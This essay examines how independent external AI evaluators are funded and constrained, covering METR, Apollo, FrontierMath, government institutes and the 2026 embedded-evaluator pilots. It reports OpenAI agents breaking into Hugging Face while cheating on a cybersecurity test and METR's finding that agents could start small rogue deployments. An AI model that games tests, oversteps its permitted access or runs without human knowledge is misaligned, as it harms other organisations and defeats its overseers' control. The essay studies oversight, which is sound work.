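| METR | Donations | Voluntary | Its own reports, after companies remove confidential details |
| Apollo Research | Fees from those it works for | Voluntary | Its own reports, with similar limits |
| Irregular | Investors and customers | By contract | Often through the developer's own report |
| AVERI | Donations | Does not carry out audits | Its own research |
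| UK AI Security Institute | Government budget | Voluntary | Some reports public, some findings private |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government budget | Voluntary | Some reports public, some findings private |

### Depending on a company for access

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have financial ties to AI companies. These companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and testing an agent on long tasks uses many tokens. METR takes no money from the companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens".

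In the formula from the first section, free tokens work like a fee. If an evaluator receives tokens worth $1 million a year and the other numbers stay the same, a lenient report protects $1.2 million ($1 million × 0.4 × 3), almost five times the expected penalty of $250,000. A well-funded evaluator could remove this temptation by paying for its tokens.

It cannot buy access to an unreleased model, however, because only the developer can provide that access. Fee pooling would not solve this either, because a company that cannot withhold the fee after a harsh report can still refuse to take part the following year.

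METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discusses the effects unusually openly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to stop.

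The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential information, and METR told readers about these redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so a fifth company could have joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings.

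METR admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced its design of the project and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each choice is easy to defend alone, but together they favour the companies. Still, METR published a worrying conclusion about four companies even though it depends on them for access and cooperation.

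METR can also face a self-review problem, even when it isn't paid. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for risk assessments and has advised developers on their safety policies. METR's *Careers* says it helped propose this kind of policy, which most major developers have since adopted. METR may therefore be criticising its own idea if it finds that such a policy works badly.

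Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer, and METR said something similar in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it denied ever having claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

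### FrontierMath

A company can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of several hundred original maths problems. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

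On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

| When | What Epoch disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| While mathematicians were writing the problems | That an AI company was paying, without naming it | Some of the mathematicians |
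| November 2024 | The benchmark, with no mention of OpenAI | The public |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's support | Readers of the revised paper |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's ownership of the problems and access to most solutions | The public |

The January disclosures followed a complaint on the online forum LessWrong, where an Epoch contractor wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

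Epoch kept back the solutions to 50 problems to check whether a model did worse on those, but nobody outside OpenAI had verified o3's score when the company announced it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

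No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers, so the damage was mostly to the appearance of independence. Mathematicians who might have refused to help OpenAI did not get the choice, and anyone comparing o3 with a rival's model in December did not know that OpenAI owned the test.

Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's role alongside the benchmark, and it withheld part of a harder set of problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch another $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. An organisation with that much support can more easily turn down a contract with a secrecy clause.

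### Two plans for better audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors get secure access to a developer's confidential information and check its claims about safety and security. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because a model can do harm before it is released. The auditors' conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update.

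The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no current audit could rule out the kind of fraud that PIP committed with its breast implants.

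To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers
- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor
- cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor or the other way
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the developer

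They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation.

Disclosing conflicts in each report helps that report's readers, but a public register would also show all of an auditor's clients in one place and how much of its income came from each. The paper's closest proposal is for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality. Some of the paper's contributors worked for METR, Apollo, AVERI and UL Solutions, which could all gain work or influence under such a system. Those affiliations are a reason to look carefully at the paper's preference for private auditors, though its proposed rules would mostly restrict organisations like these.

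AEF-1, a more modest standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and openness of an outside evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, plans to use it to document the terms of an evaluation at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* already discloses that OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs, approves the staff and can ask for redactions. Readers can use these facts to judge how far to trust the results. But evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and no law requires a developer to accept its conditions.

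Neither plan has the force of Sarbanes-Oxley's list of forbidden services. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued for a rule closer to that list, under which an evaluator working inside an AI company would have no other significant business with that company.

### Would strict rules leave enough auditors?

The main objection to strict rules is that few people understand these models well, and most of those people work for the developers, used to work for them or have friends there. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading companies for staff. If the rules excluded everyone with a past or social connection to a developer, the remaining auditors might be independent but easy to fool. After Europe adopted stricter rules for medical devices, it had a long shortage of certifiers.

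Brundage and colleagues propose combining organisations, so an auditor that lacks expertise in, say, biology can subcontract the work or join a consortium. A cooling-off period also excludes people only temporarily, and Apollo's rule removes only the person with the conflict while the rest of the team continues.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on social ties, which would probably disqualify most of the field, than against a ban on other business with the client. The ban on other business would hardly affect METR or Transluce. It would mainly exclude large consulting firms, which can afford to choose between auditing an AI company and selling its products.

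### Pooled fees and public evaluators

Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing systems for products and services from aircraft to radio equipment. They found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when information is sensitive, checking is expensive, risks are uncertain and failures could hurt outsiders. Aviation authorities, for example, help design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only oversees the firms.

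By these criteria, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle security audits and reviews of company management under public oversight. An authority could keep a pool of approved firms and appoint them by expertise. Public bodies in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

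The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits work, so it cannot show that public auditors do better. Public auditors could help with access, though, because a government can require a company to provide it, while METR can only request it. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

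Fee pooling would be harder to arrange for AI than for public companies' accounts. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's levy, so none of them matters much to its budget. If five AI developers funded a voluntary pool equally, each could cut the pool's income by 20 per cent by leaving. The payments would have to be compulsory, and some authority would have to collect them.

### The British and American institutes

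Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million and later reported funding of £66 million a year. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and priorities. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024.

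These institutes do not need fees from developers, but they too tested models through voluntary agreements. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models but identified them only by colour, so the public could not tell which company's safeguards had failed.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government said it had agreed with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute's department was therefore seeking help from a company whose models the institute tested.

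The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would also serve as the industry's main contact in government, assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

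Its best-known publication that year evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable than American models and easier to hijack. Lutnick presented the report as evidence of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but readers had reason to wonder whether the center would have published an equally harsh report on an American company.

Governments are entitled to change their priorities, and both institutes kept much of their technical work. The changes do not show that anyone altered a test result. But neither institute had its own law setting out its duties, so a minister in either country could redirect it with an announcement. In February 2025, a researcher studying bias at a state-funded institute faced a greater risk from ministers than from AI companies.

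### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

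Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught one problem, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who arrives just before release also learns little about how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

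Amodei compared the idea to government supervisors who work inside banks. These supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot dismiss them, but they can still become too friendly with it. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, claimed that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but her recordings showed that colleagues were very deferential to Goldman. An evaluator inside an AI company would have the same daily contact with the company's staff but much less authority.

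On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord left open how the evaluators would be funded, what they could see and whom they would report to.

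### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The evaluators' open letter opposed this kind of arrangement.

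Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's fees without much difficulty. But Arthur Andersen could also have survived losing Enron as a client, and the people who run Accenture's joint business with Anthropic have more at stake than Accenture as a whole.

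On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Nonprofits in these pilots were expected to use their own money. This avoids fees from Anthropic, but it means only evaluators with generous donors can do the work.

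### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but for other findings it mainly helps the company present the problem as already solved.

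In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything their managers have not approved.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors.

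| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
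| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, no fee |

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence. But Goodfire would be judging its own work if it assessed a model it had helped correct.

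Apollo's terms let OpenAI select the employees whom Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer told Apollo that a safety monitor had been switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

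In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it considers the right to describe the restrictions it works under essential. OpenAI also may not request a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has a similar protection and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. These terms make it risky for OpenAI to hide something obvious, but they work only if the evaluators know what to ask for.

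Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though danger inside the company was a main reason for having embedded evaluators. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can challenge OpenAI's managers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which the California Assembly committee's analysis quotes, would give evaluators more freedom to publish. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

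Critics said OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was harsher. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to make its evaluations deeper. It also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is much vaguer than Altman's promise, so it is easier to satisfy.

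By December 2026 the pilots had produced agreements but few results. Apollo's four-month pilot had just begun, and Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start early that month. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report on OpenAI while still negotiating with it for better access.
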